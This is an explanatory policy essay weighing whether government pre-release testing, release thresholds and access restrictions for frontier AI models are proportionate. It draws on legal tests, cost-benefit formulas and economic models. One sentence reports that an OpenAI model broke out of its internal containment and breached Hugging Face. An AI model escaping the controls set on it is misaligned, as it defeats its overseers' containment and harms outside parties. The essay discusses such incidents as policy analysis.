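# Judging whether government safety measures for frontier AI releases are proportionate

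## What governments ask for before a frontier model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A single model can write software, answer questions in chemistry or law, and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build frontier models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba also make advanced models. A release can give millions of people access to a new model's abilities at once, so some governments want to examine the model first. Countries differ considerably in what they ask for and whether they can require it.

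These requests stem from concern about capability risk, the chance that a model's abilities will lead to serious harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine sets of rules and proposals. Every US state bill in the comparison covers the same dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model carries out with minimal human control. Most of the bills also cover the loss of human control over the AI itself. They count a harm as catastrophic only when it reaches roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. European rules cover more harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

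Concern about cyberattacks drove American policy in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of a model named Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. Vulnerabilities are software flaws that let an outsider do something the makers never intended, such as reading private files. Defenders try to find these flaws before attackers do so that they can repair them. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that with such a model, malicious actors could discover and exploit flaws much faster than defenders can patch them.

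Governments have three main instruments: pre-release testing, release thresholds and access restrictions. In pre-release testing, testers examine a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the developer makes it widely available. They may, for example, set the model hacking tasks or look for a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A release threshold is the line above which a safety measure applies, and lawmakers have based it on computing power, measured ability, revenue and other features. An access restriction limits who may use a model or which of its functions they may use. Governments usually use these instruments together. They test the models that meet a threshold, and may restrict access to a model if the test result is bad.

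### The United States: voluntary terms, with pressure behind them

Federal testing began under President Biden. A 2023 executive order required companies to share the results of their safety tests, and in 2024 the new AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute was to receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the agreements continued. The institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

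In May 2026 CAISI extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements now cover most of the leading American laboratories, but they give CAISI access to models without any authority over them. CAISI also has a small budget of $15 million a year, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, which reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the tasks in Trump's AI action plan would cost $84 million.

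Mythos pushed the White House further. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described a process for releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". But on 21 May Trump pulled a draft order, reportedly out of concern that it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. According to Arnold & Porter, that draft would have asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

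This is Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section deals with releases, and it works in steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
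3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before passing it to "other trusted partners".
4. Developer and government together choose those partners, the organisations that will receive the model before the general public does.

The order's 30-day period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, such as critical-infrastructure companies, not when it is released to the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a review could be shorter. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March, the partners can have it by 31 March, and the public might get it a day later or in the summer. The total delay also depends on how long the partner stage lasts, which the order does not specify.

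The sequence makes sense as a plan for defence. Trump's order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of repairs. The head start is somewhat useful if hospitals, banks and utilities can search their own systems with a new model before criminals can use it. It is much less useful against a biological weapon, and the order makes no provision for testing biological or chemical abilities. The order also does not name CAISI. NIST's director has a consulting role, but the NSA makes the final decision.

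On paper, the order does not let the government stop a release. A clause in the third section states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, adds that the president could not have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But the clause covers only its own section, and a later section preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Ten days after the order, the government used one such authority, export control, to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and its sibling Claude Fable 5, an episode that ended in Fable's suspension. Later that month OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confined the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a group that the government had vetted. The White House maintained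 that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's eventual decision to release. The order also does not specify what happens to a developer who declines to take part, and Arnold & Porter think this leaves room for agencies to build incentives.

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, due on 1 August. The administration completed it on time, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was still unpublished when Conner (2026) reviewed it in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended White House briefings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the model's numerical parameters) to themselves, and only those that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national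 security risks. It does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Reviewers would come from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge.

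Trump's order ties the threshold to cyber ability, but these reports refer to "national security risks", which could mean much more. Without the text, nobody outside the process can tell whether officials widened the scope or only described it loosely.

A further set of commitments came on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists four commitments. Each company is to track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and block their use in cyberattacks, put a dedicated team in charge of those controls, appoint an external auditor to check them,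 and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several of the signatories already did some of this.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some after the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have its internal team, its auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a first compliance review by its board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish any work. Because the Accord applies to companies rather than individual models, a developer could meet every deadline and release a new model the same week without showing it to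 anyone in government.

### State laws

Binding duties in the United States come from the states. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, though several bills are pending. Three state laws share core requirements that CSIS also finds in most international rules: S.B. 53 in California (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), the RAISE Act in New York (short for Responsible AI Safety and Education) and S.B. 315 in Illinois. A developer must write, follow, update and publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk of severe harms. The published version can leave out commercial secrets if necessary.

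California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment, by the time they deploy it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

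In all three states, the developer does the assessment, the public and the state can read the result, and developers that break the rules face penalties. None of the states runs a licensing office. This mild approach is what remained after stricter requirements were dropped. California's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The first version of RAISE and, for a time, S.B. 53 required developers to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed that requirement from both. Illinois kept it, so the clearest difference between the three laws is whether someone other than the developer has to check its work.

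### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by deliberately trying to break its safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies may sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply.

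These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. On 2 August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. It can now demand information, carry out its own evaluations and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though developers do not need permission to launch one.

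Britain relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models before and after release if their developers agree, and publishes some of its findings. Developers have reason to agree because the institute may find weaknesses they missed, but they can refuse, and the institute has no power to delay or block a release.

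China comes closest to requiring government approval before release. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. The measures do not cover research, or services that are not offered to the public in China. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the result as veto power over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. Much of the assessment concerns content, which shows that a government can control releases tightly for reasons that are mainly unrelated to capability risk. The accompanying technical standard, TC260-003, calls for providers to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and show that at least 90 per cent of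 the answers are acceptable. Unacceptable answers include those that violate "core socialist values".

| Rules | What they require before or around release | Of whom | Can government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI agreements | Access for government testers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, by consent | No |
| US: Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' government access before trusted partners get the model | Developers of covered frontier models, by consent | Not under the order; export controls can cut off access |
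| US: White House Accord | Internal controls, safety team, outside auditor, board committee | Six signatories, by consent | No |
| California and New York | Published safety framework, risk assessment, incident reports | Large frontier developers | No approval step; penalties for breaches |
| Illinois | The same core, plus a third-party audit | Large frontier developers | No approval step |
| European Union | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Developers of models with systemic risk | No approval step; the Commission can order a model restricted or withdrawn |
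| United Kingdom | Access for government testers | Developers that agree | No |
| China | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Providers of public services that can sway opinion | Yes, for those services |

### Four verdicts on the American measures

Nearly all the current argument is about the federal measures in the United States, and critics have reached four different verdicts on them.

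Some critics find these measures too strict. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor, warned in June that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The strength of this complaint depends on how much pressure companies face to accept the voluntary terms, since a company that could refuse without consequence would bear little burden.

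Others find the same voluntary terms too weak. In a response published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Matthew Ferren called the order a good start that needed more robust policy to follow. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, took the order as evidence that people who favour the fastest possible AI development still dominated the administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more neutral, but notes that the scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal a risk.

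A third group thinks the measures target the wrong thing. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for advanced Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose makers don't need Washington's goodwill. Delaying an American model by a month achieves less if people can download the same dangerous ability for free. Another objection is that pre-release checks may come too late, because a model can do harm before it is released. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of the internal system meant to keep it off the web and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, therefore wants mandatory incident reporting and wants the government to see more of how companies use models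 internally. Sources told Axios in a September *Scoop* (2026) that the framework has no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

The fourth verdict is that the government's way of deciding is wrong, whatever it decides. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes much the same charge, citing Fable and GPT-5.6. De facto licensing means that companies need government approval to release a model although no law says so. These critics object to the missing law because, without published criteria, a company cannot know in advance what will satisfy the reviewers, and an official can ask for favours unrelated to safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public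 Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of one of the pending bills, wants Congress to give the job to a civilian body.

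## The tests for calling a measure proportionate

Supporters and critics of the American measures disagree partly because they apply different standards. The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409, for example, has a fairly predictable cost and a very uncertain benefit. It would probably pass the proportionality test in European law. It would fail under a rule based only on costs and pass under one based only on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and neither of these two results would depend on evidence about AI.

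### The three-part test in European law

Every EU measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies these conditions to the tests that the AI Act requires of the most advanced general-purpose models. Mougan and Morlock work at the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees those models, but they wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

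A measure is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim consistently and reaches some minimum level of effectiveness. For a test of an AI model, the authors define effectiveness as informational value, which is how much the test tells the evaluator about the risk in question. They list four criteria:

- **Realistic:** a hacking test should include the incomplete information and awkward system set-ups that real attackers face.
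- **Sensitive:** the test should pick up changes in ability, so a test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use.
- **Specific:** the tasks should correspond to steps in an actual attack or accident.
- **Rigorous:** the test should meet the ordinary standards of measurement science.

A test can meet each of these to a greater or lesser degree, so someone still has to decide how realistic is realistic enough.

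A measure is necessary if no less burdensome measure would work equally well. Burden includes the money and time needed to develop and run a test, as well as intrusion, such as a demand for access to sensitive parts of the model. If an evaluator would learn the same amount from two tests and one costs twice as much, the more expensive one is unnecessary. Real tests are rarely so easy to compare, because one may reveal more about one aspect of a risk and less about another. Mougan and colleagues accept that deciding whether two tests are equally effective can require a value judgement as well as measurement.

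The choice of test can be drawn as a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each testing method forms a curve, because an evaluator can put more work into the same method, for instance by running more trials. The outer edge of all the curves together is the frontier, where getting more information means accepting more burden. Any test that falls short of the frontier is unnecessary, since another test would provide as much information with less burden. But a crude test with a low burden and a thorough test with a high burden can both lie on the frontier, as happened in a comparison of three tests of cyber ability. The necessity requirement therefore rules out wasteful tests but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones is proportionate.

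The balance condition decides between the remaining model tests. A measure fails this condition only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. The paper proposes weighing the latest estimate of the model's risk, the confidence behind that estimate and the size of the developer, since the same test burdens a small company more. It recommends starting with inexpensive tests that use simplified tasks. If a model clearly fails at these, it is unlikely to manage real ones, and testing can stop. If it succeeds or the result is ambiguous, evaluators move on to more demanding tests until they are confident enough in their estimate. This approach is sensible, provided that an early failure reflects the model's limits and not a poorly designed test.

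Courts also give EU regulators some discretion in applying the three conditions when a decision depends on a complex technical assessment that judges could not do better in hindsight. Mougan and colleagues cite a 1991 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission needs "a power of appraisal" in such cases, as well as later rulings about the European Central Bank. The Commission still lost the 1991 case, which concerned a Munich university that wanted to import an electron microscope duty-free, because it had not examined the matter carefully or given adequate reasons. A European regulator with an uncertain estimate of risk can therefore expect to win if it shows its reasoning. The American framework would do badly by this standard because it was still unpublished as of October.

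Anyone judging a delay or an access restriction has to estimate how much harm the whole measure prevents and compare that with the burdens it imposes. A test's informational value is not enough, because a test could reveal a great deal about a model and still prevent no harm if the developer releases the model anyway or a rival's model has the same abilities.

### Costs, benefits and the break-even probability

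Cost-benefit analysis makes this comparison in money. For a measure that tests models before release, a simple version is that the measure pays if:

p × d × f × H > C + D × t + q × B

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the release leads to catastrophe without the measure |
| d | Chance that testing detects the danger |
| f | Share of the harm that the response then prevents |
| H | Harm from the catastrophe |
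| C | Cost of complying with the measure |
| D | Cost of one day's delay |
| t | Days of delay |
| q | Chance of a false block |
| B | Cost of a false block |

The left side is the average harm the measure prevents per release. The measure prevents harm only if the release would otherwise have led to catastrophe, the test detects the danger, and the response to the result reduces the harm. The right side is the measure's average cost per release. Compliance and delay have a cost every time, including the many times the model turns out to be harmless. Both p and H should cover only marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Otherwise the left side would count harm that would have happened anyway.

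The most disputed term is p, and the formula is useful even without it. Set the two sides equal and divide by d × f × H:

p* = (C + D × t + q × B) ÷ (d × f × H)

The break-even probability, p*, is the chance of catastrophe per release at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost. The measure is worth its cost only if the true chance is higher than p*. A critic who calls the measure excessive is therefore claiming that the chance is below p*, while a supporter is claiming that it is above. They can then argue about that chance directly, using real numbers.

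Halving the chance of detection doubles the break-even probability, p*, so a review with a weak test is justified only for a much more dangerous model. If testing detects nothing, or if nobody acts on the result, the left side of the formula is zero and the measure cannot be justified however likely a catastrophe is. If p* is above 1, the measure would be too expensive even if catastrophe were certain. If delay makes up most of the cost, a review half as long needs only about half the risk to justify it, as long as the shorter test is equally good.

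Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. A false clearance lets a dangerous model through, which happens with probability p × (1 − d). A false block delays or stops a model that was safe enough to release, which happens with probability q. Only a better test can reduce both errors at once. With the same test, reviewers can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. For example, stopping a model at the first worrying result catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones. Extra strictness is worthwhile as long as the rise in d, multiplied by p × f × H, exceeds the rise in q, multiplied by B.

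When dangerous models are rare, most blocks will be mistakes. Suppose that one release in 1,000 would lead to catastrophe and that reviewers wrongly block one safe release in 100. Even if they never miss a dangerous model, about ten blocks in every eleven will be false. The reviews would still do more good than harm if a catastrophe were more than about ten times as harmful as a false block, assuming that a block prevents all the harm and leaving aside the burden of compliance and delay. Counting false blocks is therefore not enough to show that a review is excessive.

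Officials may not weigh the two errors evenly, a complaint economists have made about drug approval for decades. A harmful medicine has identifiable victims, whereas patients who miss out on a delayed one may never find out, so regulators have reason to be too cautious. With AI, officials can also face the opposite pressure, because a government worried about Chinese competition, as Trump's reportedly is, has a reason to clear models quickly.

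A full analysis would add two terms to this version of the formula. One would count the benefits people lose when reviewers rightly stop a dangerous model that is also very useful. The other would count the head start that Executive Order 14409 is partly meant to give defenders, which could prevent harm even if the government's own tests find nothing. A harder problem is that the formula treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. Many people do not accept this when the loss is millions of deaths, and there is no agreed figure for H if the loss is human extinction.

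### Which guidance American agencies follow

US agencies analyse proposed regulations according to the 2003 version of Circular A-4, a guide from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023, but on 31 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling OMB to restore it (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so the following month, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In the 2003 version, OMB advises agencies to use break-even analysis when they cannot quantify important benefits, so the approach above is standard American practice. The two versions discount future costs and benefits at different rates, but this matters little for harm that could follow within months of a release.

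The Circular applies to agency regulations. A president's order is not one, and a voluntary framework isn't one in the usual sense, so the administration could introduce the 30-day review without publishing an estimate of any term in the formula.

Trump's order of January 2025 also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings must offset the new costs. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* criticises this standard for effectively comparing costs with savings instead of benefits. The criticism is fair, because a regulation that would prevent a catastrophe faces the same hurdle as an equally costly one that would achieve nothing.

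However, the rule may not apply to frontier AI. It covers guidance documents and memoranda as well as formal regulations, but it exempts anything issued for a military, national security or homeland security function. A review led by the NSA would probably be exempt, while a similar review run by a civilian agency to protect consumers might not be, even if both agencies asked developers for the same thing. This gives officials a reason to describe AI safety as national security, whatever the actual danger.

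### Precaution and the worst case

Other standards leave out cost. An early draft of the EU's AI Act would have required companies to reduce the risks of certain high-risk systems "as far as possible". According to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), this left no room for considering cost and contradicted the Act's commitment to proportionality. The wording was also vague enough that companies might set the limit to suit themselves. A developer can nearly always run one more test, so a duty to do everything possible sets no point at which it can stop testing.

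In its common form, the precautionary principle allows governments to act against a serious threat before they have scientific certainty. It is binding in EU law, where it applies alongside proportionality. Mougan and colleagues reconcile the two by giving considerable weight to continued testing until evaluators are adequately confident in their risk estimate. Under this reading, uncertainty justifies more testing, but not tests that waste money.

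A much stronger form of precaution is the maximin rule, which requires choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of releasing a model now is a pandemic and the worst outcome of a month's review is a month of lost business, maximin favours the review. The choice is the same whether the probability of the pandemic is one in ten or one in ten billion, so no evidence about that probability could change it.

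Maximin is a strange rule for most decisions, since a person who followed it would never cross a road to buy lunch. The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it made sense only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the other options that are hardly acceptable. Stephen Gardiner adapted these conditions to environmental policy in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) and added that the feared outcome must be realistic.

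Reliable probabilities are scarce for frontier AI, so it meets that condition. The condition about gains is hard to satisfy for a ban or a delay of several years, because many people care a great deal about the gains, especially if they expect AI to produce new medicines. It is much easier to satisfy for a 30-day review, which gives up very little if the model proves safe. The case for maximin is therefore strongest when the measure is mild.

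The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from *Laws of Fear* (2005) by Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama. He argues that every option carries risks. Banning nuclear power, for example, avoids one danger but may lead to more burning of coal, which is also dangerous. If a government must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, it may neither regulate nor refrain from regulating. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

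The objection applies easily to AI releases, since the same model can help criminals attack a hospital's computers and help the hospital fix their security flaws first. Releasing the model and holding it back are both risky, and an official who fears only the risk of release will think precaution clearly favours delay.

Defenders of precaution reply that it should apply only to catastrophic and irreversible harm. Sunstein accepts a version of this, which he calls an anti-catastrophe principle. The narrower rule avoids the paralysis if only one side of the decision carries such a risk. For example, waiting a month for a better coding assistant does some harm, but far less than a new pandemic would. The reply is weaker for cyberattacks, because defenders and attackers want the same abilities, and a long delay might leave essential systems open to an attack that the model could have helped prevent.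 Someone who believes that American delay could give China a decisive military advantage also sees a risk of catastrophe on both sides.

The reply also depends on where "catastrophic" begins. American state bills set the threshold at roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A loss of that size would be terrible, but a large country can recover from it, and governments routinely compare costs and benefits for risks of this scale. Maximin is much easier to defend when a society could not recover from the harm.

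### The value of waiting

Irreversible harm can justify delay even for someone who rejects maximin. Suppose that releasing a model would bring society $10 billion if it is safe and cost $100 billion if it is dangerous, with a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth $4.5 billion on average (95 per cent of $10 billion, minus 5 per cent of $100 billion), which is better than never releasing it.

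But suppose a month of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would cost $1 billion in lost benefits if the model is safe. The developer could wait for the result and release the model only if it passed. Waiting would be worth $8.55 billion on average (95 per cent of $9 billion), nearly twice as much as releasing now.

The advantage of waiting disappears if the harm is reversible. If the government could withdraw a dangerous model after only $5 billion of damage, releasing now would be worth $9.25 billion, and waiting a month would be a mistake. The advantage also disappears if nobody learns anything during the month, because the same release would follow with the same risk, and waiting would be worth only $3.55 billion. Defenders of a delay have to show both that the harm would be hard to undo and that the delay would produce useful information.

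Some models' harms are harder to undo than others. A company can switch off a closed model that runs on its own computers, although it cannot undo an attack that has already happened. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Delaying release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, which the federal framework reportedly excludes.

### Economic models of how fast to adopt

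Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out the value to a whole economy of waiting to adopt a new technology. In their model, each of many industries can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that causes a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Society learns only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there is a flaw.

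In the simplest version, an industry should switch when:

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − gₙ)]

Here N and O are what the industry produces with the new and the old technology, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that the flaw exists, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it does, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The bracket contains the loss from being stuck: all the future output of the old technology, plus the damage that exceeds what the new one produces. (δ is damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.)

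The paper then assumes a 20 per cent chance that the flaw exists. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also covers lesser disasters. If the flaw exists, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries cannot switch back, and damage is one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. By the formula, only about 3 per cent of industries should have switched after 20 years.

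If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The most surprising result is that faster growth calls for slower adoption, because it makes a disaster worse and makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters less. This depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is indifferent to risk as such, so the caution in their model comes entirely from irreversibility and learning.

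They also find that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, which is a reason for government to step in. A tax on each industry's use of the technology could correct this, if the government knew the likely damage in each. A cruder policy is to let low-damage industries decide for themselves whether to adopt the technology and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. Restricting some functions of a frontier model is similar.

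The model gives little direct support for a 30-day delay. With the paper's numbers, a month without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of a flaw from 20 per cent to about 19.9 per cent, so society learns almost nothing from waiting alone. A short review therefore needs an effective test to justify it. According to the paper, the right values for its numbers are hugely uncertain, and faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

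The most direct challenge to their assumption about learning comes from Gans (2025). *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* argues that if regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and lost jobs as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market. The argument is convincing for these examples, since a school can notice that a tool is harming pupils and respond. It applies poorly to biological weapons, because regulators would be learning from an attack that no one could undo.

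A regulator could also learn from small-scale use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator should first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide between full release and withdrawal. They prefer this to a tax because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what each one expects.

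*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both waiting and use when a company may know more than its regulator and may care too little about harm to others. The best policy in the model is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can expand a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as new information arrives. The company may always go slower, but in the model it does so only when caution also serves the public, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows. This policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows it to have. Unlike maximin, it takes account of how likely the technology is to be dangerous.

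A staged release, first to trusted partners and then to the public, looks somewhat like a speed limit, and the researchers' result offers some support for that part of the American scheme. But their limit tightens or loosens with the evidence. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's review ends after at most 30 days regardless of the findings, and the order does not tie the length of the partner stage to the results.

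## How much harm a release could add

In the cost-benefit formula, p and H count only the harm that a release adds, so estimating them requires comparing the world with the release to the world without it. Criminals were breaking into hospital networks long before language models existed, and textbooks have described dangerous pathogens for generations. A government that skips this comparison will find almost any measure worthwhile if it blames a new model for all of these dangers, and none worthwhile if it assumes the model adds nothing because the information is already online.

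### Estimating marginal risk

An estimate of marginal risk needs five pieces:

1. The attacker. A teenager, a criminal gang and an intelligence service differ in skill, money and patience, so help that transforms the work of one may be useless to another.
2. The task. "Cyberattack" is too broad, because writing a scam email and taking over a company's network require different abilities.
3. What existing tools already allow. These include search engines, older AI models and any open-weight model the attacker can download.
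4. What the new model adds. It may raise the chance of success, cut the cost or tempt more people to try.
5. What defences absorb. A software flaw is worth little to an attacker once most users have installed the repair.

Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain attack, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success against current defences. That makes an average of 0.01 successes a year. If a new model leads two more groups to try and raises every group's chance to 1.5 in 1,000, the average rises to 0.018, so the release adds 0.008. Attributing the whole 0.018 to the model would overstate its marginal risk by more than a factor of two. If defenders use the same model to bring the chance back down to 1 in 1,000, the release adds only 0.002, all from the two extra groups.

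Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, borrowed the method from computer security for a debate about open-weight models. It has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the method to two dangers and found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, but little risk from automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used tools to find such flaws for years, and defenders could use the new models too.

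The second verdict concerned the models of early 2024, but it remains more useful than most because Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumptions behind it, which readers can now check one by one. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The hardest choice in the method is the baseline. In November 2026 the developer Reflection tested whether its open-weight model Beam would give novices more help in planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, already did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that in a small trial, the Beam group's plans scored lower than the Kimi K3 group's. The comparison is fair in one way, because a person who wants such help can download Kimi K3 today. However, the exercise stayed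 on paper, so it did not test whether any of the plans would work.

A baseline that moves with each release can hide the total increase in danger. If ten developers each release a model 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, even though the danger has grown to about 2.6 times its original level. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show the total increase. But only the moving baseline shows what blocking the latest model would achieve, so a government needs both.

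### Cyberattacks

The evidence of new ability is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic announced a preview version of Mythos on 7 April 2026. In the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have commercial reasons to advertise a leap, so the tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are stronger evidence.

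AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first consists of separate puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. No model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos solved 73 per cent of them. Two years before the Mythos test, at about the time Kapoor and colleagues reached their verdict, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks.

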